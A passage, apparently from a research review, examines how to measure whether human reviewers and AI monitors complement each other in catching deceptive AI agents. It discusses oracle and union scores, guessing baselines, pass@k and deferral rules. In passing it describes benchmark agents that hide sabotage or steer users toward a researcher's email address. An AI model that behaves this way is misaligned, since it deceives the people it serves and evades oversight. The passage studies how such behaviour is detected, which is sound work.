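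The best support for Xu and colleagues' reading is the content of the disagreements. In Hidden Agenda, the seven items that only humans got right involved social engineering, such as an assistant steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address. The six that only the AI got right all involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues call the two sets of errors almost perfectly non-overlapping. A split this clean would occur by chance only once in 1,716 tries, and even with one item out of place, the probability stays under 1%. They chose the categories after seeing who had been right, which weakens the result, but the categories aren't arbitrary because they follow the tasks that the dataset's designers had given the assistant. A proper test would sort new transcripts into these categories before scoring them.

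The SHADE-Arena pattern is less convincing. Humans tended to catch things that resemble everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as incorrect allocation amounts. Xu and colleagues also cite the 60% disagreement rate as a great opportunity, but coin flips would differ from any overseer's answers on about half of all yes/no items, which is not far from 60%. The human committees were also right on only 42.2% of the transcripts, worse than chance. Reluctance to accuse could explain that, since two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive and reviewers who called a random 27% of all transcripts suspicious would score about 42%.

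### Oracles over many members

Researchers who combine classifiers met this problem well before language models. In dynamic selection, a system picks a different classifier for each input. *META-DES.Oracle* (2018) explains that researchers commonly compare a selection method with an oracle to see whether there is still room for improvement, and they usually find a lot.

*A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) gives an example in which a high oracle score may mean little. It uses five simple classifiers on a two-class problem. The best is right 53.5% of the time and the others about 50%, yet their oracle score is 99.5%. Five coin flips would score $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%, the chance that at least one is right. The classifiers may still be more useful than coins. Each divides the plane with a straight line, so it is reliable in some regions and wrong in others,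 and a selector could learn which regions are which. The oracle score alone doesn't show whether the classifiers have such regions or are right by luck.

Malmasi and Dras (2017), in *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization*, predict a writer's first language from essays in a second one. They warn that chance hits can exaggerate an oracle's score when there are many classifiers, so they add a stricter measure, Accuracy@N, which counts a success only if the right label is among the $N$ labels with the most votes. One classifier's lucky guess is then rarely enough to count as a success.

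The same oracle is now used to evaluate routers, programs that decide which language model should answer a query. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open models. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the best model scored 60.7% and the oracle 91.3%. If the other seven models had guessed at random, the oracle would have scored 94.8% by the formula above. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a text from four options, the oracle scored 93.7%, compared with 95.4% for the best model plus seven guessers. The real models add less than guessers would because they often make the same mistakes. A 30-point gap between the best model and the oracle on such a benchmark therefore isn't evidence that the models know different things, though these results don't show that they know less than guessers.

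Their result on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is harder to dismiss. The best model got 66.0% and the oracle 86.0%, and since the answers are numbers, blind guessing could account for almost none of the difference. But their best router recovered only 7.5% of it, so ruling out luck doesn't mean that a router can close the gap.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for 21 routing methods, many of which reach about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. It suggests that routers struggle because they must predict which model will be right before seeing any answers. Luck may also contribute on multiple-choice questions, because a router can't tell from the question which model will happen to guess correctly.

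The most ambitious use of the oracle is probably in *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the routing company Martian. The team ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and assumed a free and perfect judge that always picks a right answer if there is one. With all ten attempts, errors fell by an average of 82% compared with each benchmark's best model, hence the subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.0% and the oracle scored 100.0% with only one attempt per model. But with the same judge, 21 random guessers would get 99.8% on four-option questions.

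Leaving GPQA out lowers the headline average only to about 81%. Most of the benchmarks involve writing code or carrying out tasks on a computer, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, the score rose from 40.8% to 74.2%. Guessing doesn't explain those gains, though they still assume a hypothetical perfect judge.

Fowler and colleagues do correct for another kind of luck. An oracle that picks the model with the best measured average on each question favors models that happened to do well in those particular runs. They estimate that this inflates accuracy by 1.2% on average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a larger effect in an oracle that picks how many answers to sample for each problem. The apparent headroom was 14 points for one model and 17 for another. With separate samples for choosing and scoring, it was probably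 10 to 12 points for the first and 11 to 14 for the second. Splitting the samples is good practice, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses from a union, because a guesser with many tries is still likely to be right at least once.

Independent attempts alone can also produce a large union score. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their answers are independent, at least one is right 65.1% of the time, but someone who must choose a model beforehand succeeds only 10% of the time.

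Even where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, a second member may add only another attempt. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, asking one model three times gave practically the same union score, about 98%, as asking three different models once each. A study that attributes a union score to differences between members should therefore compare it with the score from repeated attempts by the best member, which for a human-AI pair means asking the AI twice.

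### One model, many attempts

Researchers have a name for the union over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) traces it to tests of computer code written by models and describes it as a measure of "potential performance". To estimate it, a researcher samples $n$ answers to a question, counts the $c$ right ones, and works out how often a random choice of $k$ answers would include none of them:

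$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 2 right answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 53%.

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether a high pass@k at large $k$ shows ability or lucky guesses. The debate began with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that rewards a model whenever an automatic check confirms its final answer. Models trained this way do better on the first attempt than models without this training. But in 2025 experiments by Yue and colleagues, the models without it caught up and then overtook them as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues hypothesized that a model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning before this training, which only makes it find them sooner.

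That conclusion depends on treating a rare success as a sign of ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends this, arguing that a model that fails a hard question once may still be able to solve it, and that pass@k shows whether the correct reasoning exists anywhere among the model's likely answers. The paper stops at $k=8$ and gives limiting compute as the reason.

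Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that pass@k eventually reaches 100% for any model with a nonzero chance of success on every problem. On a set of probability problems, a model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. The right answers in the test set took only 30 different values, so someone picking among those values at random would reach 97% after 100 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ instead, the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the attempts are right. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, and another is always right on half of the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but as k grows, the first model's pass@k climbs toward 100% while the second's stays at 50%. At $\tau=0.8$ the order reverses, because the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%.

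They also show that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of $\tau$, with weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. At $k=64$, about 96% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so pass@k at large $k$ almost entirely measures whether a model ever succeeds. On tasks unlike those in training, raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.025 eliminated the untrained model's advantage.

This objection seems decisive for small answer sets but is weaker where the range of possible answers is wide. There, a 1% success rate can't come from blind guessing, and a high $\tau$ would discard rare but real insights along with lucky guesses. Even with a wide range, though, the effect of guessing depends on $k$. On the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guesser would solve 6% of the problems with 64 attempts and 64% with 1,024.

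Other researchers have changed their tests to limit the effect of guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at $k=32$, on the grounds that more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *INFUSER* (2026), named after the training method it presents, leaves out pure multiple-choice tests. Its trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one up to $k=128$ on four mathematics benchmarks with open answers. On a general reasoning test, however, the two models' curves crossed at $k=4$, so excluding questions that are easy to guess doesn't always remove the crossover that started the dispute.

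### Crediting only sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the steps a model writes before answering.) Another AI model judges the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model beat its untrained version at every $K$ up to 1,024, which would mean that many of the untrained model's successes at large $K$ came from bad reasoning.

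That result is only as reliable as the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone, three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged ones. For two of the judges, acceptance fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and it fell less if the reasoning agreed with that answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted most wrong answers as well.

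The judges missed these errors in the same task they perform for CoT-Pass@k, so the misses matter even if a single altered number could be seen as a typo in an otherwise sound argument, which a sensible judge would let pass. Pass@k's average lead over CoT-Pass@k has also shrunk, from 19.7 points on an older generation of models to 4.1 on a newer one. So it remains unsettled how much of a high pass@k is luck when the answers are hard to guess.

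### Corrections for an oversight study

The simplest correction is a chance-matched baseline: report the union that a guesser would have reached with the same AI, on the same items and with the same answer options. If the AI was wrong on $W$ items and the human was right on $h$ of them, a guesser would have been right on about $W/K$. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random. The number of AI errors for which they knew the answer is then approximately

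$$g = \frac{h-W/K}{1-1/K}.$$

For the three deception datasets, $g = (28-24.5)/0.5 = 7$. Knowing seven answers and guessing the other 42, with half the guesses correct, would give 28 correct answers. The 95% interval for $g$ is wide, from zero to about 20 of the 49 items.

Real people don't guess like coins, though. Some rarely accuse anybody, and some favor the first option. A permutation test allows for such habits. Keep the AI's answers and the reference answers as they are, shuffle the human answers among the items of one dataset, and calculate the union score again. Repeat this $B$ times, say 10,000. If $r$ of the shuffles give a union at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

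$$p = \frac{1+r}{1+B}.$$

The shuffled answers include "suspicious" exactly as often as the real ones, but they no longer depend on the transcripts they are paired with. If the real union score isn't clearly higher than the shuffled one, the study has no evidence that the reviewers' reading of the transcripts contributed to it. Shuffling has to stay within a dataset, because a "yes" from a deception item would be a meaningless answer to a trivia question. Where several transcripts come from the same task, as in SHADE-Arena, shuffling within tasks is safer.

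Xu and colleagues used permutation tests to compare ways of assisting people, but did not apply them to the union. Testing the union by shuffling answers would require their item-level answers. Their published counts are enough for a related test, which shuffles the marks "right" and "wrong" instead. Within each dataset, the average human-only count across shuffles equals the count expected from independent errors, calculated earlier, and the spread shows how much that count could vary by chance.

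| Dataset | AI errors | Humans right on these | Random guesser | Shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 27 | 14 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Hidden Agenda | 11 | 7 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Web of Lies | 11 | 7 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| All three deception sets | 49 | 28 | 24.5 | 28.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28 | 9 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| FACTS Search | 24 | 11 | about 0 | 16.7 |

On the deception sets, people were right on 28 of the items the AI got wrong. Shuffling the marks gives an average of 28.6, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so human and AI errors look unrelated there. On the other five datasets combined, people were right on 57 of the items the AI got wrong, while shuffling gives an average of 86. That shortfall is more than five standard deviations, so human and AI errors overlap more than chance would produce on those datasets.

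This contrast is real, and it partly supports Xu and colleagues' view that human and AI errors are more complementary in deception detection. But guessing would also produce it, because a guesser's errors are unrelated to anyone else's, so the two baselines have to be read together. FACTS Search falls below the shuffled marks but far above the guesser, so people there clearly knew things the AI didn't, even if they struggled with many of the same items. The deception sets match the shuffled marks and barely exceed the guesser, so either complementary errors or guessing could explain their results.

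Asking reviewers for a reason would separate real catches from lucky guesses with less work than collecting hundreds more AI errors. A reviewer who calls a transcript suspicious could mark the passage that gave the agent away, and the union would count the verdict only if that passage is part of the actual deception. Guessing at random or flagging every transcript wouldn't identify the passage. Checking it is also easier than grading a mathematical argument, because the people who built these datasets know what the hidden task was. Experience with CoT-Pass@K suggests that the checker should assess the passage without knowing whether the verdict was right.

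Xu and colleagues collected only a yes-or-no answer and a confidence rating, so nobody can apply this check to their data. The check also doesn't work for harmless transcripts, because a reviewer who correctly clears one has no incriminating passage to mark. For those transcripts, the guessing baseline and the shuffle remain the only protection.

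## Finding a ceiling that some procedure could reach

Even without lucky guesses, a union score assumes an oracle that already knows the right answer and picks it. A working procedure has to choose between the two answers using only the answers themselves and perhaps some signals, such as each overseer's confidence or the kind of transcript.

### Forty disputed items

Suppose a reviewer and an AI each mark 100 transcripts as suspicious or acceptable. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, so exactly one of them is right on each, the AI on 25 and the reviewer on 15. The AI's accuracy is 75%, the reviewer's is 65%, and the union score is 90%.

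Suppose also that the AI is right in five of every eight disputes, whether it or the human says "suspicious", so knowing who said it doesn't help in deciding whom to believe. A rule that follows the AI on a random fraction $p$ of the disputed transcripts gets $25p + 15(1-p)$ of them right on average. This is highest at $p=1$, so the best rule always follows the AI and gains nothing over the AI alone, despite 15 points of headroom.

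A further signal can change this. Suppose 24 of the disputed transcripts contain computer code, and the AI is right on 20 of them. On the 16 without code, the AI is right on only 5 and the reviewer is right on the other 11. The best rule now follows the AI on code and the reviewer on everything else. It gets $20+11=31$ disputes right and raises overall accuracy to 81%, which is six points above the AI's accuracy and nine below the union score.

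The same calculation works for any signal that sorts items into groups. If $b$ is the number of items both overseers got right, and $h_g$ and $m_g$ are the items in group $g$ that only the human and only the machine got right, then a rule that picks one overseer per group can reach

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(b+\sum_g \max(h_g,\ m_g)\right).$$

Xu and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of precision rather than volume, because the items on which people can correct the AI are few and hard to pick out. Applied to their published counts, the formula gives a gain of one item, out of a headroom of 85, for a rule that uses only the dataset an item comes from. That gain comes from Hidden Agenda, where people won seven disputes and the AI six. If the rule also used whether a Hidden Agenda transcript involved social engineering or a technical threat, the gain would rise to seven items, provided the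 pattern in those 13 disputes holds for new transcripts. Confidence scores or the answers themselves might add something, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate how much.

The formula overstates the accuracy of a rule that splits the data finely. If every item has its own group, the larger cell always contains the right answer and the formula gives the union score. Even the invented signal could be due to chance. If the reviewer and the AI were equally reliable on disputed transcripts without code, the AI would still get five or fewer of the 16 right about one time in ten. An analyst should therefore choose the groups and the overseer for each group on one set of items and calculate the accuracy on another.

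If a rule never rejects an answer that the human and the AI share, its gain over the AI equals its correct overrides of the AI minus its mistaken ones, here 11 minus 5. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a matching condition for teams in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is the more accurate member and the team keeps all shared answers, the team beats both members only if more than half of its overrides of the AI are right. In four of their seven clinical case studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In all four, clinicians who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

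### The best use of the information available

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a ceiling that covers any kind of signal. They imagine a fully rational decision-maker who knows how the signals relate to the truth, observes the signals for one item and takes the decision with the highest expected payoff. Let $V$ be the signals, $\omega$ the true state and $S(d,\omega)$ the payoff from decision $d$. The ceiling is

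$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}\left[S(d^r(V),\omega)\right], \qquad d^r(v)=\arg\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(d,\omega)\mid V=v\right].$$

$V$ can include the two overseers' answers, their confidence and any features of the item. As *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out, no agent restricted to the same signals can beat the ceiling on average. This holds however people reason.

With a payoff of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the forty disputes give $R=0.75$ when $V$ contains only the two answers and $R=0.81$ when it also shows whether the transcript contains code. Guo and colleagues call such a difference the agent-complementary information value. For decisions $D$ that somebody has already made, it is

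$$\text{ACIV}(V;D)=R(D\cup V)-R(D).$$

If $D$ is the AI's verdicts and $V$ is the reviewer's, this measures what the reviewer adds. In the example, the measure is zero without the code signal.

That zero depends on counting all errors equally. Suppose instead that a missed sabotage carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 50, the values Guo and colleagues use for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and carrying one on a dry day. A transcript that only the reviewer calls suspicious has a 37.5% chance of containing sabotage, so the average loss is 37.5 from ignoring it and 31.25 from flagging it. The best rule now flags every disputed transcript. The reviewer's warnings now reduce the average loss, although they still can't improve accuracy.

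The ceiling also depends on how common each true answer is. With no signals, $R$ is the payoff from the best fixed decision. On SHADE-Arena, where most transcripts are deceptive, calling everything suspicious beats GPT-5-mini. Where sabotage is rare, calling everything acceptable would score very well while missing all the sabotage. Accuracy is therefore a poor payoff for oversight, and a ceiling from a mostly deceptive test set won't apply to ordinary traffic.

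$R(V)$ isn't always below the union score. On yes/no items, a rational decision-maker can reverse an answer that both overseers gave if the signals show that the overseers are usually wrong on items of that kind.

#### What the experiments found

To test whether the measure predicts useful advice, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They built two AI models of nearly equal accuracy, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One also used two features disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. That model's predictions carried about 75% more complementary information than the other's, measured in squared error.

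People improved slightly more with that model. Their average error fell by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model. The gap widened when the interface also highlighted the features through which the AI added information, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. So the measure ranked the two models correctly, but most of the extra information went unused until the interface highlighted it. The researchers had built complementarity into the task, and they call the study a proof of concept.

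They then applied the measure to existing data on deepfake detection, with an AI model that was about 65% accurate. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all the signals, and unaided human judgments contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people discarded much of what the AI had shown them. On chest X-rays, radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of five AI models, and the models added information to the reports, so combining the two could in principle do better than either alone.

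The earlier paper *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares real decision-makers with the same kind of rational benchmark. It attributes part of their shortfall to following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the rest to failing to tell in which cases they should follow it. These problems have different remedies. For example, in the forty disputes without a signal, the only way to improve is to tell the reviewer to follow the AI more often, whereas with the code signal the reviewer also has to learn in which disputes to follow it.

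#### What the method needs

The calculation requires a choice of payoffs and enough labeled items to estimate how the signals relate to the truth. For complicated signals, Guo and colleagues train a model to predict the truth from the available decisions and the new signal. They take the best decision under each prediction and average the payoffs. They then repeat the process without the new signal and subtract the second average from the first.

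A flexible model can memorize the right answers, in which case it becomes an oracle and the estimated ceiling is worthless. Guo and colleagues therefore say that the model needs cross-validation (testing on items it didn't learn from) and a check that its probabilities are calibrated. A weak model misses patterns that a better one would find, so its score underestimates the true ceiling. The estimate is better described as the level that one known procedure reached on new items.

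### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Collecting labeled disputes is expensive but hard to avoid, even if each overseer reports well-calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost no rule for choosing between such overseers is safe, including "believe the more confident one".

Their theorem concerns yes/no questions and measures performance only by accuracy. Two or more agents each give a calibrated probability for every item, and a fixed, deterministic rule turns these probabilities into a verdict. Nobody knows how the agents' predictions relate to one another. They call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting, which is a very low bar. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same agent, except where another agent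 is completely certain.

In an example of this failure, built from their proof, a reviewer and an AI estimate the probability that each of 16 items is harmful.

| Items | Truth | AI's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | More confident overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | 80% | 25% | AI, wrong |
| 12 | harmful | 80% | 100% | reviewer, right |
| 1 | harmful | 100% | 25% | AI, right |

Both are calibrated, since the AI gives 80% to 15 items, 12 of them harmful, and the reviewer gives 25% to four items, one of them harmful. If we add 16 more items with the roles swapped, each overseer alone is right on 28 of the 32, and the union score is 100%. Believing the more confident overseer gives only 26 right answers, fewer than either overseer alone. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 26, because the average of 80% and 25% is just above one half.

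Calibration does not help here because it describes each overseer separately. The AI's 80% estimate is correct on average over the 15 items that receive it, but none of those items that the reviewer puts at 25% is harmful. An analyst with records of similar items would notice this and get all 32 right, so $R(V)$ equals the union score in this example. The records raise the number correct from 26 to 32 because they show how the two sets of estimates occur together.

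The general proof uses the same trick. If a rule ever overrules an agent whose estimate isn't 50%, some combination of estimates triggers it. Peng and colleagues construct a setting in which the rule is wrong whenever this combination comes up, while the agents make up for their own mistakes elsewhere. They do this for each agent and join the settings into one, where the rule does worse than every agent.

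Certainty is the exception, because a calibrated agent that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, whatever the others say. One overseer can therefore make all the decisions while the other overrides only the errors it is certain about. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far too high on the items where the other overseer disagrees. In practice, nobody can demonstrate certainty. A reviewer who has overridden the AI 60 times and been right every time could still have a true error rate as high as 5% on such overrides.

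The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rule without joint data has no guarantee, which matters for a safety case, but not that such rules usually fail. It also leaves several cases open, including squared error, where averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst agent, and questions with more than two answers, to which the proof doesn't obviously extend. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a positive result for a different kind of output, a set of plausible answers that a human and an AI build together. These sets did better than either party's alone across several domains, though a set of two answers doesn't settle whether to stop an agent.

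Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combination rules work in other settings: independence between the agents and learning from their joint record. A person and an AI may not err independently, so a combination rule for oversight would have to learn from their joint record.

### What error correlation can tell

A cheaper shortcut would be to measure how strongly the two overseers' errors correlate and infer from that whether a team can gain. If $a_H$ and $a_M$ are the accuracies of the human and the machine, $e_H$ and $e_M$ their error rates, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, then

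$$\text{union score}=1-e_He_M-\rho\sqrt{a_He_Ha_Me_M}.$$

Given the two accuracies, the error correlation and the union score can each be calculated from the other. The correlation, like the union score, therefore can't show whether anyone is able to pick the right answer. In the example with forty disputes, the correlation is only 0.06 whether the best rule gains nothing or six points.

The oracle score can still help in choosing a partner for an AI. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, and of 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. On test items, pairing either model with people gave an oracle score of at least 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models. People were therefore the more promising partner, although the deferral rules that Shi and colleagues tried produced no gain on average.

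#### A claimed critical value

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the sharper claim that a team can beat its better member only if the error correlation is below a critical value, and that for two equally accurate overseers near chance this value roughly equals their accuracy. (A different team defined the information-based ceiling.) The claim covers every rule that combines two answers and two confidence scores. It doesn't cover discussion, which may produce an answer that neither member had before.

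The published formula for the critical value can give impossible results. For two overseers who each have accuracy $a$, it reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$. This gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy, as claimed, but 3.2 at 80%, and no correlation can exceed 1. A footnote restricts the formula to accuracies near chance, yet the paper illustrates it with overseers who are 75% and 80% accurate. A companion formula for the best team accuracy gives two independent coin-flippers 75%, which is their union score, but any rule for combining their answers would score 50%.

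The impossibility claim also conflicts with a standard case. Suppose each overseer sees a signal of the truth with normally distributed noise, and the noise in the two signals has a correlation of 0.95. If each overseer is right 75% of the time, their errors have a correlation of about 0.8, which is above the claimed limit. Averaging the two signals still raises accuracy to about 75.3%. This tiny gain disappears only when the noise is identical.

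The data in the paper fit this gradual decline as well as they fit a cutoff. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, those below the critical value gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero. A high error correlation is a good reason to expect little from a team, but a low one doesn't guarantee a gain. The theoretical model assumes that confidence reflects the strength of the evidence, and GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception transcripts was no better than chance.

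#### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, get a more dependable condition by asking a narrower question. They consider a forecaster who can easily compare an AI's forecasts with their own but doesn't know how well the AI's forecasts track the truth, and they ask when the forecaster can be sure of doing better with the AI's forecasts than without them.

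In their basic model, the truth and both forecasts follow a joint normal distribution and the loss is squared error. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and $\gamma$ the highest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors. With the human forecast $\phi_H$ suitably scaled and $\theta$ as the truth, a guaranteed gain exists exactly when

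$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the human forecast's variance that is noise. If it is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shared error $\gamma$ has to stay below 0.1. This limit is lower for better human forecasters. The condition always holds if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A forecaster who knows the joint distribution doesn't need to meet this condition and gains whenever the AI's forecast adds anything to their own. These gains are measured against the human alone, so an accurate AI might still do better without the human.

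Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations on real forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 43 social science experiments, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.216. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, it was 0.963, but that figure may be inflated by miscoded outcomes in the data. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes/no question would give 0.25. People rarely forecast that badly, and miscoded outcomes would make human and AI forecasts look wrong on the same questions.

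They also tried to lower the correlation by changing the instructions to the AI. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task made it negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments brought it to −0.338. This raised the squared error of the AI's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining them with the human forecasts gave an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. A developer who chose the AI with the best solo score would therefore have rejected the one that was more useful in combination.

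#### Counting shared evidence twice

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict may also treat it as independent of what they already know, even when both draw on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this habit, known as correlation neglect, and defines an overlap coefficient $\lambda$ as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

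Suppose a reviewer has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, and the AI's verdict summarizes five, four of which the reviewer has already seen. The overlap is 0.8. If background knowledge is worth as much as the reviewer's ten pieces, the model gives these expected squared errors:

| Reviewer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Without the AI's verdict | 0.500 |
| With the verdict, allowing for the overlap | 0.493 |
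| With the verdict, treating it as independent | 0.528 |

The information in the verdict adds 0.007 and misusing it subtracts 0.035, so the reviewer ends up worse off. In this model, advice always helps such a reviewer when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if the AI is accurate enough, and the accuracy required rises with the overlap. With the numbers used here, when the overlap is above 0.75, no AI, however good, makes the assisted reviewer better than both the reviewer alone and the AI alone.

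These thresholds come from a model with normal distributions and squared error, in which the reviewer misjudges only the overlap. Amin and colleagues don't test them on data, and the overlap would be hard to measure in a real review. The thresholds are a reason to expect a real team to fall below $R(V)$, but they aren't a ceiling on what the information allows, since a reviewer who handled the overlap correctly would gain at any overlap below 1.

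### Choosing a ceiling

A report should use the most informative ceiling that its data support, and name the procedure that could reach it.

| Data at hand | What to use as the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Each overseer's accuracy, nothing about joint errors | The better overseer's accuracy. The union score is unknown. |
| The four cell counts | The union score, labeled as an upper limit for choosing between answers. Only the better overseer's accuracy is known to be reachable. |
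| Cell counts for groups that a rule can recognize without the reference answers | The grouped formula, with the overseer for each group chosen on one set of items and scored on another. |
| Answers, signals and reference answers for each item, with several hundred disputes | $R(V)$, estimated with cross-validation and with payoffs that match the planned use. |
| Records from an older AI model or a different task | The accuracy of whichever overseer makes the final decision, measured again, until new joint records exist. |

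## Testing a deferral rule against the union

A ceiling shows how much a rule could gain, but measuring the actual gain requires building the rule and testing it. The simplest such rule is selective deferral, in which the AI decides the items it is confident about and a person decides the rest.

### The procedure

1. Get a confidence score for each of the AI's answers. It can be a number the model states when asked, or the share of its repeated answers that agree.
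2. Calibrate the scores on items with known answers, so that a score of 0.8 goes with about 80% accuracy.
3. Choose the threshold below which items go to the human, again on items with known answers.
4. Apply the rule to a separate set of items that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Score the resulting answers, and compare them with the AI alone, the human alone and the union on the same items.

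On the items that the AI keeps, the rule's answers are the AI's answers, so any gain or loss comes from the deferred items:

$$\text{gain over the AI} = \text{share of items deferred} \times (\text{human accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy on those items}).$$

In terms of the four cells, this is $(h_D-m_D)/N$, where $h_D$ and $m_D$ are the numbers of deferred items that only the human and only the machine got right, respectively. If the AI is the better overseer, the capture rate is $(h_D-m_D)/h$. The union score includes all of $h$ and does not subtract $m_D$, the correct machine answers that a real rule loses by deferring.

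The formula doesn't include human accuracy across all items. People can be much less accurate than the AI overall and still help, as long as they are more accurate on the items they are given.

Step 3 can come with a guarantee. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) counts the AI's errors among the calibration items that a threshold would let it keep, then calculates the highest true error rate compatible with that count. With 5 errors in 100 kept items, this limit is about 10% at 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds will turn up some that look good by luck, so Shen makes the limit stricter as the number of candidates grows. Shen tested eleven small open models on two question sets, with 200 calibration questions in each. Only three of the 22 pairings of model and question set had a threshold with a guaranteed error rate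 of at most 20%, and none had one for 10%.

The guarantee depends on later items resembling the calibration items. It also covers only the answers the AI keeps, so people may do no better than the AI on the items it defers.

A developer can also train the deferral rule itself, using examples of what a particular human gets right and wrong. This approach, called learning to defer, goes back to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Shen notes that it requires retraining and labels from the human expert. Jain and colleagues add that it treats the human as fixed, although their own raters improved with practice. Jain's team and Xu's team instead used thresholds on an existing model's confidence.

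### A gain of 1.6 points on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a deferral rule on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the majority. Separately, 475 people judged the sentences without AI assistance from the researchers, and their majority vote became the human answer. The rule sent a sentence to the humans if the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The middle row of this table can be calculated from the other two.

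| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Higher confidence | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The formula gives the gain:

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3\%-60.5\%) \approx 1.6\ \text{points},$$

which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The rule worked because the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points on the low-confidence sentences and human accuracy fell by only 11. Those sentences were 15% of the total but contained nearly half of the AI's errors.

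Jain and colleagues don't report a union score. But the headroom can't be larger than the AI's error rate of 12.3%, so the rule captured at least 13% of that headroom.

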